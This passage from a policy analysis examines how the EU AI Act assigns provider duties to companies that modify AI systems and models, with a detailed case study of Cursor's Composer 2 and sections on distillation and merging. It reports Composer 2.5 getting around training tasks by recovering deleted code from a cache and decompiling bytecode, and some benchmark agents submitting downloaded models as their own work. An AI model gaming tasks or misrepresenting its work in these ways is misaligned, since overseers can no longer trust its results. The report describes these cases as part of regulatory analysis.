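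Under Article 25(4), a company whose system, model, tool or component is used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with that system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. The July amendments added models to this list. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore seem to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including those it does not know are using the model.

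Schnurr asks whether a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses could still owe this supplier duty, because Article 25(4) contains no matching exemption. The final amendments, which came after he wrote, did not settle the question. He also notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor could therefore stop being the provider of a customer's copy without finding out.

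### The recruitment case

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that assesses candidates from video recordings. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr thinks they would probably count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of a high-risk AI system and would have to assess it.

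Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. Suppose the retailer adds no data or features but uses the system for every job it advertises. The software is identical, so the main question is whether its purpose has changed. Schnurr would assume a substantial modification if the system moved from one Annex III use to another, but he finds expansion within a single use ambiguous. If the vendor's documents mention only entry-level shop jobs, the retailer would struggle to argue that the vendor had assessed the system for hiring accountants.

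The HR department might instead retrain the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the retrained model may treat demographic groups slightly differently. That could affect compliance, so the result of the test depends largely on whether the vendor planned for retraining.

HR might instead change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These weights are settings in the ranking formula, such as how much experience counts, not the weights inside the model. The retailer has a fairly good defence here, because a vendor that supplies a settings page presumably expects customers to use it. But the vendor may have tested only a few combinations. If experience made up 20% of the score in its tests and the retailer raises that to 80%, people who have taken career breaks could do much worse than the tests suggested.

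In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider because it made the change, but it may need a new conformity assessment. Neither the vendor nor the retailer has trained anything, so their work would not meet a compute trigger, even though a different model now evaluates the candidates.

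### Changes planned in advance

A vendor can settle many of these questions beforehand, because a change that it planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43 applies the same principle to systems that keep learning after release, if the vendor determined the changes in advance and documented them. The vendor has already assessed such changes, and AI products change so often that requiring a new assessment for every update would discourage vendors from improving them.

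Suppose a vendor's assessment allows for yearly retraining as long as the system's shortlisting rates for men and women stay within five percentage points of each other. A retrained model with a three-point gap remains within the plan, but an eight-point gap may make the retraining a substantial modification. Someone has to test the model after each retraining to measure the gap, so in this case the rule works much like a capability trigger.

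This gives the vendor considerable influence over its customers' legal position. A broad initial assessment takes more work but lets customers change more before they become providers. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for the vendor. Vendors of recruiting systems assess their own products, so no outside body checks the plan before release, and a vendor could describe its planned changes so loosely that almost any change would fit.

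Even a careful plan covers only the vendor's own system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system rates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the same rating now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Patients may then be at greater risk, although probably neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

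### A recruiting tool built without changing any weights

Schnurr also considers a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose.

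The company has not changed any weights, so its modification compute is zero and it cannot meet the one-third criterion for models. The two rules measure different things, so a company can be the provider of a system without being the provider of its model, or the reverse.

Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. An employer might give all its staff a general assistant, which some HR employees then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills while still ranking people themselves. University teachers might use one to write sample answers, then mark exams against them by hand. If such uses were enough to change the intended purpose, many employers and universities would become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks could be disproportionate. If they were not enough, an employer could avoid the duties by letting its staff ask a chatbot for much the same comparison of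 candidates as the recruiting tool produces.

AI agents add a further difficulty, because an agent with access to a company's files and software might start sorting job applicants as one step in a larger task. Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies a system's purpose, but in this case nobody has decided to change it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments* adds that components which jointly influence a decision count as one system. The guidelines deal only with classification, so they do not settle whether the agent's developer or the company using it is responsible.

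### Why the test suits general-purpose models badly

The substantial-modification test compares a changed system with the one that its provider assessed. A recruiting system, for example, has documents that state its purpose and evidence that it performs acceptably. A general-purpose model has no such baseline, because the Act does not require a conformity assessment for models and developers offer them for almost any use. If someone removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, there is no assessed purpose to compare the result with. The Commission therefore uses a separate test for models, based on significant change.

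General-purpose systems such as chatbots usually lack an assessed baseline too, but the European Commission still considers them to have an intended purpose. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

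This reading could change who is responsible for the recruiting tool. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that are not yet high-risk. If the chat system was already high-risk, its developer would have had the high-risk duties from the start. The company building the tool would take them over only by rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or creating what amounts to a new system of its own. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude recruitment throughout their materials, which could also free them from the duty to help under Article 25(2). A company that ignored the exclusion would become the provider and have no right under that paragraph to the developer's documentation.

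Even with a good baseline, the test would miss much of what concerns regulators about modified models. For example, fine-tuning that enables a model to find and exploit software flaws does not by itself give any system a purpose listed in Annex III.

### CERRE's recommendations

Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance. They would cover new functions that create risks, significant changes in performance, and changes in properties such as bias. He also proposes lists of changes that do and do not count, modelled on the worked examples and flowchart in EU guidance for medical-device software. Routine updates would generally not count. To stop small updates from adding up unnoticed, the office could consider periodic checks on their combined effect, although he warns that these would add to compliance costs. The Commission's guidelines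 on models contain no equivalent check for a chain of modifications.

He asks for clearer rules on when expanding a system's purpose counts as substantial, how to treat general-purpose systems and agents, and what companies must tell each other. The July amendments partly meet the last request by listing what the original provider must share. He also wants related EU laws to use terms such as "safety component" consistently.

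Schnurr also recommends against reading the Act's limits on testing so strictly that they impede useful tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and developers often route some customers of an existing product to a new version before releasing it fully. Under a generous reading, however, an experimental version could rank someone's real job application.

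CERRE's members include regulators, universities and companies, and the series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Schnurr takes full responsibility for the paper, but companies that often update AI products would benefit from a narrow reading of substantial modification. The case for exempting routine updates is also weaker when a system is used to evaluate people. If retraining makes a recruiting system less fair, applicants are harmed and are unlikely to know about the update. The suggested periodic checks would help, but only if someone other than the vendor could see the results.

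### The timetable and the missing guidelines

These rules do not apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The July amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruiting tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay also covers Article 25, so neither the retailer nor the company with the recruiting tool would take on a provider's high-risk duties before December 2027.

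A vendor that puts a recruiting system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until the vendor significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is awkward to apply because the definition of substantial modification depends on an initial conformity assessment, which older systems may never have had.

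The Commission has promised guidelines on both substantial modification and Article 25. In September 2025 the AI Office told EU countries that it would separate its guidance on classification from its guidance on who has which duties, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025). In its draft guidance on classification, released in May 2026, the Commission said it was still preparing the guidelines on Article 25. The July amendments require it to issue them but set no date. Neither set of promised guidelines appears to have been published since. Vendors preparing for December 2027 must therefore decide which future changes to include in their assessments without knowing which ones the Commission will consider substantial.

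## Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5

When the European Commission set the one-third criterion in July 2025, it conceded that few modifications might meet it. Eight months later, the US company Cursor (legally Anysphere) released Composer 2, a modified model that, by the company's own account, exceeded the criterion about nine times over. Cursor makes a code editor where AI agents write and change software, and it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

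### The launch and the missing name

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2*, it described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pre-training starts from an existing model, which Cursor did not name.

The technology site VentureBeat reported that a developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy and found an outgoing request whose model identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", apparently short for Kimi K2.5 plus reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model.

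Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. VentureBeat nevertheless thought Cursor might not have met the licence's attribution requirements at first, and Digital Applied (2026) still considered that question unresolved in May.

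Cursor then published a full account of the training. Rush introduced it in *A technical report on Composer 2*, naming Kimi K2.5 in the first paragraph. Cursor kept Sanger's promise when it released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, stating in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2.

### How Cursor trained the model

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared Kimi with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi did best on questions about coding knowledge, but DeepSeek was better at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

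In the first stage, Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. It used most of this stage's compute on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 so the model could handle long programming sessions. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.

Cursor tested the value of continued pre-training on a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three versions different amounts, then put each through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards at the end.

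The second stage updated all the model's weights through reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. For each task, the model worked in a simulated Cursor session with the real product's tools, such as a file editor, a command line and web search. Cursor rewarded attempts whose code was correct, concise and well engineered, and penalised wasted steps, more heavily on easy tasks. In sessions too long for the model's memory, the model summarised its work and continued from the summaries, and the final reward covered the summaries as well as the code.

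Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to pick solutions it could already find occasionally. If that were all it did, the model would succeed more often on a single attempt but would solve no more tasks when given several attempts at each. Cursor found that both measures rose during training, which suggests that the model learned to solve tasks it couldn't solve before. That would make it easier to argue that the modification changed the model's capabilities significantly, which is the underlying test in the EU guidelines. A regulator might reasonably count reliability too, because a model that does something dangerous reliably is worse than one that does it one time in twenty.

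### What the scores show

Cursor tested the base model and Composer 2 on the same three coding benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers, which typically have short, vague instructions and require changing many lines of code. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests them on fixing problems in existing software projects. The figures for Composer 2.5 come from Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

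| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not reported | 61.3 | 63.2 (newer version of the test) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which company tested Kimi K2.5. Both companies tested the same weights, so the difference comes from how they ran the test, including the software around the model. Cursor also trained Composer 2 to work in its own software, which gave it an advantage there over the base model. A law based on how much a modification improves a model would have to specify the test conditions, or modifiers could choose ones that made the improvement look small.

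The largest gain is on Cursor's own benchmark, but an outside comparison of Composer 2.5 suggests that the improvement extends beyond Cursor's tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Composer 2.5 running in Cursor scored 63 on a coding index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Anthropic's best combination of model and coding tool and 65 for OpenAI's.

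### Applying the one-third criterion

Cursor has not published its training compute in FLOP, but it has said what share of the total came from the base model. That is enough for the one-third criterion. If the base accounts for a share s of the total, the modifier's compute relative to the base's is

modification ÷ base = (1 − s) ÷ s

This exceeds one third whenever s is below 75%. A modifier that knows the ratio therefore does not need to know the base model's absolute compute.

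Dataconomy quoted Robinson as saying that about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base" for Composer 2. Cursor's modification therefore used about three times as much compute as the original training run. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder reported that Cursor put 85% of the compute budget into its own additional training. That leaves 15% for the base, so the modification used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base.

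Reports differ on whether Robinson meant that a quarter of the compute or a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model. VentureBeat, Dataconomy and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) report that he meant compute, while The Decoder's March article says "pretraining". Read literally, The Decoder's version would mean that Cursor's continued pre-training was three times as large as Moonshot's pre-training, with reinforcement learning on top. That would have required more than 46 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely, and Robinson's quoted words support the compute reading. Under either reading, the modification exceeds one third of the base model's training compute.

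Cursor has not said what it included in its share of the compute. It might have counted failed experiments or evaluations, which the Commission excludes, or attempts generated during reinforcement learning, whose status is unclear. Even so, Composer 2 meets the criterion if at least 11% of the compute that Cursor attributes to itself counts, and Composer 2.5 meets it if at least 6% does.

Fireworks' involvement probably does not change who made the modification, because Cursor ran the training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Fireworks ran copies of the model to generate attempts, and that Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights after each training step. This differs from the case the Commission left open, in which a cloud company tunes an open-weight model on a customer's instructions.

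Even if Cursor meets the criterion, it is a provider under the AI Act only if Composer 2 is also a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code and that it could not write poems or help with taxes. If this were strictly true, Cursor could argue that the model does one narrow job, like the speech-transcription model that the Commission excludes. The argument looks weak, because Cursor began with a general-purpose model and Composer 2 still has to understand instructions, answer questions and write plans. But Cursor's published tests cover only coding, so they do not show how much of Kimi's general ability Composer 2 retains.

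No authority appears to have said whether Cursor is the provider of either Composer model, and there seems to be no published legal analysis of the case.

### Whether the total passes 10^25 FLOP

The share also makes it possible to estimate total compute, given an estimate for Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied gives a figure of 15.5 trillion training tokens, which is the count for Kimi K2, the earlier model that Moonshot developed into K2.5. With 32 billion parameters in use per token, that gives

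6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is probably too low, because it leaves out the training that turned K2 into K2.5. Build Fast with AI (2026) interprets a chart from Cursor as showing that Kimi K2 accounts for 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute and the step from K2 to K2.5 for another 7.5%. If so, K2.5 took twice as much compute as K2, or about 6.0 × 10^24 in total. All the figures below are estimates based on these assumptions, and neither company has published them.

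| Model | Estimate counting K2's training only | Estimate including the step to K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 (base share 25%) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 (base share 15%) | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

In both columns, the base model is below the 10^25 FLOP level for presumed systemic risk, and both of Cursor's models are above it. At the chip prices assumed earlier, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would have cost between $19 million and $37 million, so Cursor is a very different kind of modifier from the hobbyist with a $130 fine-tune.

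The finding that Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 FLOP is less secure than the one-third result. It holds only if at least 79% of Cursor's claimed compute counts under the lower estimate, or at least 23% under the higher one.

If the estimates are right and the Act's other conditions hold, Cursor would have the full systemic-risk duties for Composer 2. Moonshot would have only the lighter duties for Kimi K2.5, unless the Commission designated that model as posing systemic risk. This division seems reasonable, since Cursor did most of the training and knows most about the result. But Cursor would also have to assess abilities that came from Moonshot's data, which it may never have seen.

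Cursor has published little that indicates what such an assessment would find. The technical report on Composer 2 has no results on dangerous capabilities. Handy AI noted that Composer 2.5 came without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Cursor may have run tests without publishing the results.

### What a capability trigger would catch

A capability trigger would avoid this accounting, but whether it covered Composer 2 would depend on the test used. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly lower than GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models at the time. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 61.7, while OpenAI reported scores above 75 for each of its two best models. A rule for models that match the most advanced ones would cover Composer 2 if it relied on CursorBench, but probably not if it relied on Terminal-Bench.

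Lawmakers also care less about coding in general than about particular uses, such as breaking into computer systems. A model that has become much better at working through a large codebase and running commands may well be better at finding security flaws too, but none of the three benchmarks measures this directly. During Cursor's Terminal-Bench runs, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored these as failures. Safeguards can therefore lower a model's score, and removing them can raise it, without any change in the model's abilities.

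A trigger can depend on how capable a modified model is or on how much the modification improved it. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released a model in September 2026 that illustrates the difference. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) names the model's base as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.5. It reports that further training raised the score on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

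A rule based on the size of the improvement would be more likely to cover Composer 2, which gained 25 points on CursorBench, than SWE-2, which gained about six points on a different test. A rule based on the final score might well cover SWE-2, but a threshold below 44% would also cover Kimi K3, so Cognition's training would not be what put SWE-2 over the threshold. Legislators need both the gain and the final score if they want to hold modifiers responsible for what they add, but only the final score if they just want to find dangerous models.

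Testing the base model would not have predicted the result either. In Cursor's own tests, GLM-5 beat Kimi K2.5 on all three coding benchmarks, including 59.6 against 47.3 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor built on Kimi anyway, and Composer 2 scored well above GLM-5 on CursorBench. Cursor had deliberately ignored such benchmarks when choosing a base, because reinforcement learning can change a model's ability to work as an agent so drastically that the base model's scores are a poor guide to the final product. A regulator who used those scores to decide which open-weight models needed watching would have put GLM-5 ahead of Kimi K2.5.

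A coding score can also miss changes in how a model behaves. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave it tasks that required rebuilding a deleted feature of a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's specification. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Both solutions got around the intended exercise but would have passed a test that checked only whether the program worked. Cursor noticed because it monitored the training. Moonshot had no part in these runs and could hardly have reported the behaviour, which is a good reason to give the modifier the duty to test.

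Specialisation might also weaken a model in other areas. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, staff from Cursor and Fireworks argue that a model has finite capacity and that Cursor gains by devoting all of it to software engineering. If Composer 2 had become worse at chemistry, a law might sensibly require less biological and chemical testing of it than of Kimi K2.5, but someone would first have to measure how its abilities had changed across fields.

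### What happens when the base is secret

Cursor's mention of continued pre-training implied that Composer 2 had a base model, but the launch post did not indicate whether Cursor or another company had made that model. If Cursor had made it, Cursor would have been the original provider, responsible for documenting the whole model, not only its changes. Hiding the base model would mainly have made it hard for others to check which duties applied and who held the missing information. It would not by itself have let Cursor avoid provider status.

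An undisclosed base model can make a modified model look too small for the systemic-risk rules, even if the modifier reports its own compute accurately. On the lower estimate, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 took 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who knew only that figure would have placed the model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Adding the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP from Kimi K2.5 brings the total to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

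Applying the one-third criterion also requires knowing the base model's compute, or at least the ratio, and an outsider who doesn't know the base can find neither. Cursor presumably knew the ratio all along, since Robinson gave it within hours, so only Cursor could apply the criterion. Customers didn't know the base either. A company whose security policy ruled out Chinese models could not have applied that policy to Composer 2 at launch, and if researchers had found a hidden flaw in Kimi K2.5, Composer's users would not have known that it might affect them.

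Capability triggers work better here, because a tester can measure what the finished model does without knowing where it came from. But a rule based on improvement needs a base model for comparison. Responsibility still depends on the model's origin under either kind of trigger, because a regulator who finds a dangerous ability has to know whom to ask about it.

An undisclosed base model is hard to detect when the modifier keeps the weights private. Composer 2.5, for example, is available only through Cursor's own products, so outsiders cannot compare its weights with Kimi's. Fynn identified Composer 2's base because Cursor had left a descriptive name in its network traffic. A developer could easily have removed that clue by renaming the model.

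Companies also have commercial reasons to conceal which base model they used. VentureBeat pointed out that Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion rested partly on its reputation as a research company, and that customers and governments were wary of Chinese technology. A company might therefore conceal its base model even if it had no wish to evade AI rules. A duty to disclose the base model to the regulator, confidentially if necessary, would address much of this problem without requiring a public announcement.

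### Cursor's later models

Cursor has since moved towards training its own base models. According to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), its chief executive previewed a general-purpose model in June 2026 with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch with SpaceX on more than 100,000 chips. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first joint model was close to release by early July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early result of their work together. A model trained from scratch has no base model, so the one-third criterion does not apply to it and its developer is the original provider.

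Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that in November Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If Cursor rebuilt Composer on another company's open-weight model, the one-third threshold would change with the new base model, and a different company would hold the original documentation.

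## Distilled, briefly fine-tuned and merged models

Cursor probably used tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing on Composer 2, enough to put it well over the one-third threshold. Other modifiers have raised a model's scores by similar margins, on different tests, for about $20. The clearest examples date from early 2025, because their developers published enough detail to compare the cost of the modification with that of the base model. Newer models easily outperform these early examples.

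### A thousand examples in 26 minutes

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build one. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths competitions, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They kept 1,000, favouring hard and varied questions with long reasoning. They then used these examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters.

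The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the training made five passes over them, or 23.5 million tokens in all:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7) = 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which implies 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model and 1.3 millionths of that for the modification. The modification took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At the speed assumed throughout, that gives a higher estimate of 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2.9 millionths of the base model's compute. Renting the chips would cost about $21. The team would have needed over 100,000 times as much compute to meet the one-third criterion.

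The resulting model, also called s1, solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a US maths competition, compared with 8 for the base model. The team raised this to 17 without changing the model's weights. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of training. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as the original, and the resulting model solved 16 problems. A model trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11. A week after the release, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the training on the same 1,000 questions as the original, but with reasoning written by R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On the following year's AIME, the new version solved 15 problems and the original solved 8. With 30 problems per test, a difference of one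 or two could be luck, but a difference of seven is less likely to be.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek had used R1 in a similar way on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six open-weight models, four from Qwen and two from Meta's Llama family, on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. About three quarters of the examples involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data, for a total of 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens.

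For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this training took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% to 0.07% of the base model's compute, and would cost roughly $3,400 to $5,200. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the share was 0.06% to 0.09%.

The table compares s1 with two models that DeepSeek made from the same Qwen family, one by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning alone.

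| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1, without the "Wait" trick | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7 | 50.0 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 62.1 | 55.0 |

The "before" column is only approximate for DeepSeek's two models because DeepSeek started from the plain Qwen2.5-32B, not the Instruct version, and did not publish the plain version's scores. Test conditions also vary, and a later table in *s1* puts the distilled model at 58.3 on AIME 2024, not 72.6. Even the lower figure is more than double the Instruct model's score.

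The ratio stays small even with much of the teacher's compute included. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours creating the examples, considerably more than it would have needed to train the 32-billion-parameter student. Including those hours brings the total to about 0.3% of the base model's compute. Including all the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 model into R1, some 147,000 chip-hours in total, brings it to about 6%. The modification would exceed a third of the base model's compute only if V3's pre-training, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, were also included, and the Commission does not count a teacher's training.

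The threshold in the Commission's abandoned April 2025 draft, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would have covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which took between 3.6 and 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would have fallen just below the threshold, and s1 would have been below it by a factor of about 300.

### Expressing gains as training compute

Researchers had noticed well before R1 that cheap changes can have large effects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement:

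compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute an unmodified model would need to match the modified model's score.

One example in the review is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and maths, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The most that any technique used as a one-time outlay was about 10%, well below a third of the original training compute.

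These figures show that training compute can understate a modified model's capability. A modification equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on some tasks makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform those tasks like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, while barely changing its cumulative compute. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP.

However, Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They could often give only lower bounds, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also stressed that such gains are often confined to one domain, whereas extra pre-training tends to improve performance in most domains. For example, the fine-tuning behind OpenAI's InstructGPT produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

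Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the same measure to reasoning models. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on tests of science and maths. OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's extra training used, so outsiders cannot compare the gain with the one-third criterion.

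### AI agents as modifiers

Making s1 took a team of skilled researchers, but by 2026 AI agents could do similar work by themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small open-weight base model, ten hours on one H100 chip and a benchmark on which to raise the model's score. The agents found their own data and chose their own methods. The study covered four base models and seven benchmarks, and the chip time for each pairing cost up to $30.

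Ten hours on one chip uses at most 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. For Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is 0.002% of the original training compute. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, it is 0.015%.

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% on the same test with the same time limit for several cooperating agents that picked training methods from a library of research papers. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2%. The table gives *TrainExplorer*'s results on five of the benchmarks, averaged over the four base models.

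| Test | Base model | Base model with solved examples in the prompt | After ten hours of training by agents | Developers' own finished versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
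| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average, all seven tests | 7.5 | 18.1 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Part of the improvement is superficial. The base models scored below random guessing on GPQA because they often failed to answer in the required format. Showing them a few solved examples raised the average to 18.1% without any training, so the best agent in March had added only about five points beyond that. By November, the margin had grown to 21 points.

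Agents also make it harder to establish where a modified model came from. Rank and colleagues found that some agents broke the rules by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. A company that delegates fine-tuning to an agent could sell a modified model without knowing what its base model is, and could not then apply the one-third criterion correctly.

### How merging works

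Merging needs even less compute, because it involves no training. The simplest method is a weighted average of the parents' weights. If θ₁ to θₖ are the full lists of weights of k parent models with the same architecture, then

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ

where the mixing proportions α add up to 1.

A second method uses task vectors. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, so it records what the fine-tuning changed:

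τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The person merging adds several of these changes to the base, each multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₖτₖ

Suppose a base model has only three weights, and two people fine-tune it, one for maths and one for coding.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Maths model | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
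| Coding model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Maths task vector | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
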